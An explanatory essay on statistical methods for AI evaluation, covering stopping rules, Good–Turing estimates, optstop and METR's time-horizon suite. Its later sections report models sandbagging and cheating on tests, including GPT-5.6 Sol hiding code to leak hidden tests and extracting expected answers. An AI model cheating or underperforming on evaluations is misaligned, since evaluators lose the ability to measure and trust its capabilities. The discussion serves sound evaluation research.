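Husain and Shankar call their stopping point "theoretical saturation", a term the sociologists Glaser and Strauss introduced in 1967 for research based on interviews and observation. A category is saturated when further data no longer help the researcher develop it. The original definition, quoted in full in *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017), also requires that the researcher "goes out of his way to look for groups that stretch diversity of data". Someone who reads only refund chats will soon stop learning anything new, but hasn't met this condition.

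Later researchers used "saturation" more loosely. Saunders and colleagues distinguish four meanings, including that no new themes appear and that interviews merely start to sound repetitive. They point out that any claim of saturation is a prediction about unseen data, based on the data already seen.

In interview studies, that prediction often seems to come true quickly. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) describes an earlier study of 60 interviews in which 70% of the 114 themes turned up in the first six interviews and 92% in the first 12. But these are percentages of the themes the study eventually found, so every study reaches 100% by its last interview.

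Interview themes are also much more common than most product failures. If 55% of a population would mention a theme, six random interviews have a better than 99% chance of including it. A failure that occurred in 55% of an assistant's chats would be obvious with little or no evaluation.

### What 100 traces can miss

Suppose the company draws its traces at random, and a failure occurs in a share p of all chats. The chance that n traces contain no example of it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

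| Share of chats with the failure | Missed by 100 traces | Missed by 300 traces | Missed by 3,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 74% |

Someone who reviews 100 traces will almost certainly see a failure that affects one chat in 20, but will miss a failure that affects one chat in 100 more than a third of the time. If the company handles 50,000 chats a month, that rarer failure affects 500 of them.

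The same formula gives an upper limit on how common a failure can be if the reader looked for it and never found it. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. By this "rule of three", after n random traces without the failure, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 traces.

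To show that a failure occurs in fewer than one chat in 10,000, the company would need to review about 30,000 chats and find none with that failure. Husain and Shankar's longer guide, *AI Evals*, suggests spending 30 minutes on 20 to 50 outputs. At that pace, reviewing 30,000 chats would take 300 to 750 hours. A judge model could do the reading, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of good chats, a person would still have to check about 300 false alarms. Any failures the judge missed would make the estimated upper limit on the failure rate too low.

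The rule of three covers one named failure at a time, but many rare failures can add up. Suppose the assistant has 20 failure modes, each affecting a different 0.5% of chats, for a total of 10%. On average, reviewing 100 traces would reveal about eight of them, leaving 12 undetected that together affect 6% of chats.

### Good–Turing estimation

The reader can't count those 12 undiscovered failure modes, but can estimate how often they occur from the ones seen only once:

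chance that the next trace shows an unseen failure mode ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of failure modes that have appeared exactly once, and n is the number of traces. If 100 random traces contain nine failure modes, four of which appear only once, the estimate is 4%.

This works because a trace contains a failure mode missing from the other 99 only if that failure mode appears once in the whole pile. If the four such failure modes are in separate traces, then four of the 100 traces would have shown something new had they been reviewed last. The estimate also works in the example with 20 rare failures. On average, about six of them would appear exactly once in 100 traces, so the estimate would be 6%, which matches the true figure.

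Those are averages, and the estimate from any single sample of 100 can be far off. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is less than 1/n, which puts the typical error below 10 percentage points for 100 traces. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any pattern of failures, but at 95% confidence it allows an error of up to 52 points for 100 traces. An estimate of 4% is therefore a useful hint that the company should keep reading, but it is too rough to report as a measured risk.

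Even so, it is better than stopping after a run of traces with nothing new. Twenty such traces in a row are compatible with a 14% chance that the next one shows a new failure mode. Guest and colleagues propose checking runs of two or three interviews, and three in a row are compatible with a 63% chance. (They acknowledge that meeting their threshold doesn't guarantee saturation.)

### Software testing as species discovery

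Ecologists use Good–Turing estimation to judge how many of a forest's animals belong to species they haven't yet found. Böhme applied it to fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of semi-random inputs to other software to try to make it crash. He treated each path that inputs take through the software's code as a species.

In his main example, a fuzzer called AFL spent a week testing a library that reads image files. The figures for the first day show how misleading the time since the last discovery can be:

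| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Time since last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |

The Good–Turing estimates support continuing after 12 hours and stopping after 24. Someone who relied on the time since the last new path might have done the opposite.

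AFL never made the library crash, but Böhme could still estimate an upper limit on the chance that the next input would. Any input that crashes the program must belong to a species the fuzzer hasn't seen, so a crash can't be more likely than a new species, whose probability Good–Turing estimates.

Estimating the total number of species is harder. Böhme used a formula called Chao1, which relies on how many species have been seen exactly once and exactly twice. After 12 hours, the estimate was about 6,370 paths. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimate had fallen to 5,408.

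### Three ways to get a falsely low estimate

Good–Turing estimation requires traces drawn at random from a stable source. Böhme allows any sampling method that stays the same throughout testing, and his results apply only to inputs the fuzzer can produce. The Husain–Shankar procedure changes its sampling method after trace 30, when the agent starts looking for more examples of failures the reader has already found. Each time it succeeds, a failure mode seen once becomes one seen twice, so the estimate falls towards zero even though nobody has looked for new failures.

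Searching for similar cases is still a good way to collect examples for a judge, but the company needs a separate random sample for the estimate. *AI Evals* recommends including some random traces in every batch, and the company could count failure modes in only those traces.

The estimate also depends on how the reader sorts failures. Suppose the four failure modes seen once are a wrong delivery date, a wrong warranty period, a wrong shop address and a wrong phone number. If the reader merges them into "wrong information", no failure mode has appeared only once, and the estimate drops from 4% to zero. Splitting categories too finely raises the estimate. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that this happens when a program sorts texts by the words they share, because it leaves paraphrases in separate groups. Before calculating the estimate, the company should settle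 its categories by asking which failures need different repairs.

Finally, the reader has to recognise a failure when it appears. The support agents who believed a kettle with a hairline crack was safe would pass every reply that said so. They could read 30,000 traces, find no dangerous advice and conclude from the rule of three that it occurs in fewer than one chat in 10,000. Böhme's guarantee likewise covers only errors that the fuzzer's crash detector can identify.

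*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate from situations missing from a sample to those that appear in it too rarely. If only two chats in a sample come from customers with a cracked kettle, the sample technically covers these customers, but the company knows little about how well the assistant serves them.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

A trace in which the assistant behaved well may still have been a near miss, since the same message could produce a bad answer on another run. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such near misses to predict failures that haven't happened yet. For each test message, they measure the probability that the model's answer will show a particular behaviour. They can sample many answers or, for one exact wording, read the probability directly from the model.

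The larger a set of messages, the riskier its riskiest message tends to be. Suppose the highest probability of failure is 10⁻⁶ among 100 messages and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues found that it often keeps shrinking by about the same proportion with every tenfold increase in the number of messages. The highest probability would then be about 0.2% among 10,000 messages and about 1.7% among 100,000.

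To make a forecast, they turn each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of messages that score above ψ, and a and b describe the line. Extending the line shows what score to expect from, say, the riskiest message in 90,000. The approach relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods larger than any on record.

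In the main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 messages for each of 19 topics on which a model should refuse to give dangerous chemical or biological information. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some forecasts were far worse. The average error was a factor of about 50, ranging from about 100 when they started from 100 messages to about 20 when they started from 1,000. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the messages instead of the ten riskiest, was off by a factor of more than 200. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, while their method did so 34% of the time.

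A smaller test was closer to ordinary use. The team sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 messages and checked them for useful dangerous information. When no message in the test set had more than a 50% chance of producing such information but one in the larger set did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. The forecasts also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, though Jones and colleagues caution that such answers may not reflect how a model behaves in open-ended conversations.

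The kettle company could use this method to estimate the risk that its assistant will reveal another customer's address. With 1,000 messages and 100 answers to each, it would have 100,000 answers to grade, but a program could check them for addresses. The method can't discover failures nobody has thought of, because the tester has to name the behaviour first. It also assumes that future messages will resemble the test messages, but people who want to break a model switch approaches when one fails. Each forecast depends on ten data points and comes without a margin of error, so a company with only 100 test messages shouldn't rely on it.

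### WM-Cov: three conditions for stopping

A stopping rule can also combine several kinds of evidence. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose one for testing self-driving software in simulators that generate traffic and react to what the car does. Over a recent window of simulated drives, three quantities must all be small:

1. the growth in coverage of the required driving situations;
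2. the number of newly discovered failure modes;
3. the width of the uncertainty interval around the estimated failure rate.

The tests must cover every required situation, and the share of drives spoiled by simulator faults must stay below a limit. The limit matters because simulators produce many false alarms. In one collection of 1,219 recorded events, 690 were faults in the simulation rather than the driving.

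The third condition keeps the test going until the tester has a precise estimate of how often the known failures occur. Saturation alone doesn't ensure this, because a tester who has found nothing new for a while may still have only a vague idea of how common those failures are.

Cui and colleagues have proposed the rule but done little to test it. In their one illustration of stopping, on a pool of traces they constructed themselves, testing ended after 66 traces, compared with 109 when they selected traces for coverage alone. But they describe this version of the rule as checking coverage, new failure modes and simulator faults, and don't mention uncertainty. With 66 random traces and a failure rate near 50%, the interval around that rate would still be 24 percentage points wide. They also don't report which failures in the rest of the pool the rule would have missed, although they could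 have checked. They acknowledge that their evidence doesn't establish that any amount of testing is sufficient for safety.

Two other results suggest that the rule would be hard to apply. In an audit of 141 labels, exact agreement was only 41% (a kappa of 0.281), mainly because of disagreements over which failures were duplicates. The second condition depends on that distinction, since a failure counts as new only if it isn't a duplicate. The other result is that when WM-Cov selected 100 traces from a collection of 1,219 events, 99 were genuine driving failures, compared with 19% of the whole collection. That is an efficient way to collect failures, but a failure rate calculated from the selected traces would be about five times too high, so the third condition needs its own random sample.

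### Improving a product cheaply

Husain and Shankar could reply that most of these criticisms hold their rule to a standard it wasn't meant to meet. A product team wants to find the problems that affect many customers and fix them at a reasonable cost. Reviewing 100 traces is useful for that purpose, since a random sample of that size has a 95% chance of including any given failure that affects at least 3% of chats. *AI Evals* describes its advice as opinions about what works in most cases, and tells teams to weigh the cost of each new test against the harm the failure does. It also acknowledges that small random batches can miss rare cases and recommends targeted searches for them.

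*AI Evals* suggests that teams keep reviewing at least 100 fresh traces in each cycle, typically every two to four weeks, and after any major change. A company that reads 100 random traces every four weeks will have read 1,300 after a year. It is then almost certain to have seen a failure that affects 1% of chats, and has a 73% chance of having seen one that affects 0.1%. If the worst likely outcome is a late refund, reading 30,000 traces before launch would be a poor use of money.

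This is a good defence when customers can tolerate a failure until the team finds it. A wrong delivery date does little harm the first few times, and the company can apologise and correct it. But if the assistant tells one customer in 1,000 that a cracked kettle is safe, the yearly review has a 27% chance of missing the problem, and somebody may get an electric shock before anyone reads a trace that shows the mistake. For failures like that, the company should write test items in advance, have an engineer grade them, and decide beforehand how low the failure rate has to be.

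## optstop: repeating tests until the estimate is precise

A language model's results on the same test item can vary from run to run, so evaluators often repeat every item a fixed number of times. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, argued that fixed counts waste runs on some items and may be too low to give precise estimates for others.

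Suppose the kettle company runs its 200 items ten times each. The assistant passes the simplest refund item every time, so the last few runs add little information. On an item about a parcel the courier marked as delivered, it passes five times and fails five, so its true pass rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The wasted runs cost little for a customer-service chat, but some evaluations of advanced models now take hundreds of millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*. The paper introduced a free program called optstop to reduce the waste.

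### How the program decides to stop

The method comes from Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*. As results arrive, optstop calculates a credible interval for each item and for each group of items, such as one model's results on one task. A 97% credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 97% probability, if the statistical model is right. The main rule is to stop when

W < δ

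where W is the width of the interval and δ is a target that the tester chooses. With δ at 0.05, the program stops once it has an estimate to within about 2.5 percentage points either way.

Items and groups need different targets, which optstop allows. Even if the assistant passes an item ten times out of ten, optstop's interval for that item is still about 25 points wide. A 5-point target for single items would therefore never stop the testing of an item within ten repetitions, and optstop could reduce the number of runs only by stopping whole groups.

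For a group of pass-or-fail items, optstop uses a hierarchical model, which estimates every item's pass rate and the spread between items together:

logit(θᵢ) = μ + σzᵢ

Here θᵢ is the chance of passing item i, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The typical item has a logit of μ, σ measures how much items differ, and zᵢ is item i's position relative to the typical one. The model pools information across items, so if the assistant fails an item on both of its first two runs, the model pulls that item's estimated pass rate from zero towards the rest of the group. After ten failures it pulls much less. The program then averages the θᵢ and puts an interval around that average. If the interval is narrow enough, optstop cancels the group's remaining runs, including those of items it hasn't tried yet.

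optstop also has a fallback, called stabilisation, for intervals that shrink too slowly to reach the target. It fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops the test if the line is nearly flat. AISI says that at this point "the data has nothing more to tell us", which is too strong. An interval's width normally shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs, so the curve always flattens, but doubling the runs still cuts the width by 29%. When Pilditch tested the fallback with its settings loosened a hundredfold, it stopped after about a fifth to a quarter of the planned runs, whether the target was 0.05 or 0.005. A tester who stops this way should report that the estimate missed its target.

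If neither rule applies, the group runs to its planned limit. The program doesn't add runs beyond that limit, so the tester has to decide whether to use the runs saved by early stopping on unresolved items.

### Nine settings

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, covering three kinds of score (pass or fail, a rating from 0 to 10, and a continuous score), each at low, medium and high performance. The three pass-or-fail settings used GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard mathematics problems and GPT-4o on two sets of exam questions. The other six used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on writing tasks, with answers cut off at 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens to vary their quality. Each setting had about 200 items and ten repetitions. Optstop ran in "shadow mode", so it completed every run but recorded where it would have stopped.

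It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, with a mean of 81%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores changed by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

The savings depend on the starting plan. GPT-4o's run on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, would have stopped after 815 of 1,980 trials. If the plan had been two repetitions per question, or 396 trials, optstop would have saved nothing. Running fewer trials without optstop would also have worked well. Pilditch drew random samples of the same sizes as the shortened runs, and their average scores came within 0.017 of the full result on the pass-or-fail settings. Unlike random sampling, optstop offers a way to find a suitable number of trials during the test.

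AISI says the program made these savings "without impacting score estimates", but the paper's evidence for this is less firm. Pilditch compared full and shortened runs item by item to test whether the average difference was clearly within a small margin (0.02 for pass-or-fail scores). Six settings passed, and three were inconclusive because a larger difference couldn't be ruled out. The average difference pooled across all nine was only 0.0003, so there is little sign of a general bias.

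The item-by-item comparison also leaves out any item that the shortened run never reached. Four settings would have stopped after 54, 100, 142 and 152 trials, before a full pass through the 200 items. For the setting that would have stopped after 100 trials, scores on the items in both runs differed by 0.003 on average, but the overall score moved by 0.022. Most of that change apparently came from the missing half of the items.

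This makes item order important. If a suite starts with its easiest items and the program stops after 54, the score will be too high. Testers need to shuffle the items, an option that is off by default in Inspect, AISI's evaluation software. Even with random orders, results for the middling 0-to-10 setting were unstable. When Pilditch replayed it in 15 orders, the estimated most common rating varied between 0.35 and 0.45 of the maximum.

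### Why 815 trials were enough

A simple count gives a rough check on these stopping points. For independent pass-or-fail trials, the number needed for a 97% interval of width W is

n = p(1 − p) × (2 × 2.17 / W)²

where p is the success rate and 2.17 is the number of standard errors on each side of a 97% interval. With W at 0.05, the three settings compare as follows. (The last stopping point is inferred from the average saving.)

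| Setting | Success rate | Simple count | optstop's stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, hard mathematics | 5% | about 360 | 318 |
| GPT-4o, GPQA Diamond | 50% | about 1,880 | 815 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 83% | about 1,060 | about 460 |

Pilditch's appendices show that the fallback does not explain why GPQA Diamond needed fewer than half the expected trials. Stabilisation would not have stopped any of the nine settings. Eight met the width rule, and the middling 0-to-10 setting stopped under a special rule for widely spread ratings. That rule checks whether the program has a stable estimate of the spread, and it ended the run while the interval for the most common rating was still 0.10 wide, twice the target.

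The likelier explanation is that optstop's interval covers only the items in the test. Pilditch calls its target the population-level success rate, but the formula averages the pass rates of the tested items. Repeating a question reduces only the uncertainty from GPT-4o's varying answers, and GPT-4o probably got many questions right or wrong nearly every time. The simple count treats every trial as a new question, so it also includes the variation between questions.

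One of Pilditch's simulations supports this reading. He generated items at random from a larger population and ran each ten times. A 94% interval contained the population's true success rate only about 80% of the time. In his set-up, the choice of items contributed exactly as much variance as the answers did, so an interval that ignored the choice of items would be too narrow by a factor of √2 and should contain the true rate about 82% of the time.

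The narrow interval is therefore right for benchmark accuracy (GPT-4o's score on these 198 questions) but too narrow for generalized accuracy (its performance on all the similar questions experts might have written). If the stopping point of 815 reflects the variation in answers, the choice of questions alone gives a 97% interval nearly 12 points wide.

Like any margin of error, the interval also can't show whether the suite is missing a kind of item, such as questions about lost parcels, or whether the answer key is wrong. If a good assistant fails an item on every repetition, the company should check the key before accepting the score.

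### Rare successes

Stopping early is most dangerous when success is rare but important, such as when a model occasionally completes a cyberattack. At a true success rate of 1%, the simple count requires only about 75 trials, and 47% of runs of that length would contain no successes.

When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, δ. If δ is 0.05, the actual interval has to be narrower than 0.01. Optstop also makes the fallback five times as strict.

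None of the nine settings tested this safeguard, because the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data with success rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 15%. The 1% data happened to contain successes in only 0.65% of trials. Without the safeguard, the program stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times the actual rate. With it, the program stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. Factors of 10 and 50 used most of the 2,000 available trials but improved accuracy little.

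But in this test the safeguard applied to any estimate below 10%, not the default 1%. At the default threshold, the program's early estimate of 2.7% would not have triggered the safeguard, even though this was the case it was meant for. Evaluators looking for rare successes should probably set the threshold well above 1%.

They should also keep dangerous tasks in a separate group. The GPQA Diamond setting had run each question about four times when it stopped. If a group tested that many times included a cyberattack the model could complete one time in ten, all four attempts would fail 66% of the time, even though the group's average was precise.

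### Deciding the size in advance

The older approach is to calculate how large a test needs to be before running it. A power calculation starts with the smallest difference that the tester wants to detect and the risk of missing it that the tester will accept. For two models that answer the same items, Miller gives this formula:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / d²

The symbols mean:

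- n is the number of items, and d is the difference to detect.
- z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.
- ω² is the variance, across items, of the gap between the two models' true pass rates.
- σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances from each model's changing answers, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of repetitions.

Only the last two terms inside the brackets shrink with repetition. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 970 items, assuming that ω² is 1/9 and that the answers don't vary. If each model's answers have a variance of 1/6, as in another of his examples, a tester needs about 3,880 items with one answer each, or 1,260 with ten. The second plan needs a third as many items but more than three times as many runs, so it makes sense only when items are expensive to write and runs are cheap. With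 198 items, a tester can't reliably detect a difference smaller than about 6.6 points, even with unlimited repetitions.

Miller advises against removing the variation by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, because this changes the behaviour under test and can make the estimate worse. If a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, removing the randomness turns each chance into a certain pass or a certain fail. This triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the tests can't reduce it.

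The company can use a power calculation and optstop together. The calculation shows whether 200 items could ever be enough to answer the company's question, but it requires variance estimates from earlier tests. Optstop can measure the variation as the tests run and cancel unnecessary repetitions, though it can't make up for a shortage of items.

### Choosing the most informative items

Adaptive testing saves runs by choosing different items for each model. It relies on item response theory, which examiners use to place test-takers and questions on the same scale. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

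P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(t − b)))

where t is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. An item tells the tester most about t when P is near 50%. With a held constant, an item that the model has a 95% chance of passing provides only about a fifth as much information. An adaptive test therefore gives harder items to models that do well and easier ones to models that do badly.

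Pilditch cites a study by Li and colleagues that reduced the number of items by up to 90%. But the tester needs to know each item's difficulty in advance, usually from the results of many earlier models. Those results don't exist for a new suite, or for one that tests a dangerous capability no earlier model had.

Adaptive selection can also reduce coverage. If nearly every assistant gives the right advice about a cracked kettle, that item does little to measure general ability, and the program will rarely choose it. The company still needs to test it, because a wrong answer could injure someone. With optstop, every item remains eligible, but the run may end before reaching it. If a suite had five cracked-kettle items among 200 and the program stopped after 54 in random order, there would be a 20% chance that it had missed all five. Putting those items in a separate group would solve this.

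### Attempts that end too soon

A repeated test can also give a precise underestimate if every attempt is too short. AI agents work through a task in many steps, and evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent can use. An agent that needs 10 million tokens will fail every time at a limit of 2.5 million, and more repetitions will make the tester more confident that the agent can't do the task.

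In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that agents solved about 8% of its short cyber tasks only after the token limit reached 10 million or more. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the length of cyber task that the leading models could complete 80% of the time from about two hours of a skilled person's work to about 14. The higher limit also made progress among models released over the past year look about 60% faster.

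The effect varies between suites. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the limits on five public suites for six models and measured the average gain over the usual published limit:

| Suite | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
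| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two software suites showed small gains, but their usual token limits were already high. AISI found that increasing the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on them by about 25%, so the small gains don't show that agents can write software with few tokens. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and gains varied widely between models.

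Part of the improvement also came from allowing up to 999 submissions per attempt and counting an attempt as a success if any of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 8.3 without it. Repeated tries with feedback are a realistic test of hacking ability, because an attacker can often see whether an attack has worked. But a patient who asks a chatbot a medical question usually can't tell whether the answer is right.

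To judge whether a limit is high enough, McFadyen and colleagues look at how fast the score is still rising when the tokens run out:

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

Here g is the gain in percentage points that a tenfold increase in the limit would bring if the recent trend continued. If doubling the limit raised the score from 60% to 61%, g would be 3.3. They treat a g below 1 as weak growth. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on AISI's short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million. Those scores are therefore lower bounds on what the models can do.

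Testers could use the tokens that optstop saves to run longer attempts. At 1 million tokens each, the 1,980 planned trials in the GPQA Diamond setting would use about 2 billion tokens, enough for 815 trials of 2.4 million tokens each. But a higher token limit can change the success rate, so the tester would have to start a new estimate instead of combining the longer attempts with the old ones.

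## METR's task suite and the EU code of practice: ruling out a dangerous capability

A developer who wants to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous has to rely on the model's failures. Evaluators can't let a model attack a real power grid to see whether it succeeds, so they use substitute tasks. They argue that any model that could do the dangerous thing could also do these tasks, so a model that can't do them when tested at full strength can't do the dangerous thing either.

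The first step fails if the tasks require a skill that the dangerous act doesn't. A model that fails a task because it misreads a chart may still be able to write a computer worm. The second step fails if evaluators give the model poor tools or too few tokens, or if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. If the model passes the tasks, evaluators can't use the argument at all. The tasks therefore have to be easier than the dangerous act but too hard for the model, and fewer tasks meet both conditions as models improve.

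Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. A model with the capability would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and one without it 20% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 0.7%. If poor tools would make a dangerous model fail half the time, a failure lowers the chance only to 6.5%. If the test is easy enough that harmless models also pass it 95% of the time, a pass leaves the chance at 10%.

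### From human hours to a time horizon

METR, which ran the study of software maintainers, has a task suite that AI companies and forecasters often cite when they discuss how close models are to working on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the suite's main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works.

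METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It runs the model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

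A model can sometimes complete tasks longer than its time horizon. With h at 4 hours and β at 0.6, it would succeed on 70% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 16-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. Real results are also uneven. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If one success is enough to do harm, a model with a 4-hour horizon could still be dangerous on a task that would take a person 16 hours.

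The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has complete instructions and a result that a program can check. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons measured this way greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives him some support. In October, by the company's own estimate, its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In May, METR had estimated that the task length at which a leading model succeeds half the time was at least 16 hours.

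That is a serious problem for anyone using time horizons to predict how much work AI will take over. It matters less for ruling out a dangerous capability, because a model that can't do the tidy version of a job is unlikely to manage the messy one.

METR used the suite this way when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk step up from GPT-5. The risks it assessed were that a model might automate AI research or might copy itself and operate outside anyone's control. Both would presumably require much more than six hours of skilled work. METR also considered whether OpenAI had changed the model's design, tools or training in ways that would make old comparisons unreliable, and found no change that mattered for these risks.

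To check whether GPT-5 was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, METR used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning and asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" about whether the results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that sandbagging was unlikely. The review also found many instances of the model cheating.

### Five tasks at the top

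In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that would take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Changing the tasks also changed earlier results, raising GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowering one GPT-4 version's by 57%.

Models reached the top of the new suite within months:

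| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The first two rows are METR's January figures. The third comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and many of the human times for those tasks are guesses. In March METR (2026) reported that it had corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less. Choices in the analysis matter more when few hard tasks constrain the curve.

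When METR added the Mythos result in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on a report by The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. If a model passed all five, an evaluator could be 95% confident only that its true success rate on tasks of that length was above 55%, and if it failed all five, the true rate could still be as high as 45%. Six runs per task improve the estimate for those five tasks but provide little information about others.

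More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. Timing two experts on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, and models might have improved again by the time METR finished.

Longer tasks also may not be harder for AI in the way that the scale implies. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. There could be another flat stretch above 16 hours, where the suite has too little data to reveal it. A developer assumes there is no such stretch if they argue that a model with a 16-hour horizon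 is far from managing a dangerous project because the project would take a person six months.

### 11 hours or 270

In June 2026 METR ran the suite on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained three very different horizons. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

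METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures. It also calculated how its results would change if it discarded them or counted them as successes. The second column below shows how the same choice affects an imaginary set of 100 attempts, with 40 honest passes, 30 honest failures and 30 that involve cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Imaginary pass rate | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon |
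|---|---|---|
| Failure | 40 of 100 (40%) | 11.3 hours (interval 5–40) |
| Discarded | 40 of 70 (57%) | about 71 hours (interval 13–11,400) |
| Success | 70 of 100 (70%) | over 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the first figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure is nearly seven working weeks. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

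A larger suite would narrow each interval, but the treatments would still give different results. With 1,000 imaginary attempts in the same proportions, the pass rates would still be 40%, 57% and 70%. Evaluators don't have the ground truth about whether the model could have solved the tasks honestly, so they have to assume that it couldn't if they count cheating as failure, or that it could if they count cheating as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating would be fair if the model cheated at random, but it may well cheat more on tasks that it finds hard. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

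How to score a run in which the model cheats depends partly on the danger the evaluator is testing for. If the kettle company's assistant copied the refund from an answer key it found, the company would learn nothing about whether the assistant understood the policy. But if an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into computer systems, breaking into the test environment is relevant evidence, and scoring it as a failure would discard that evidence.

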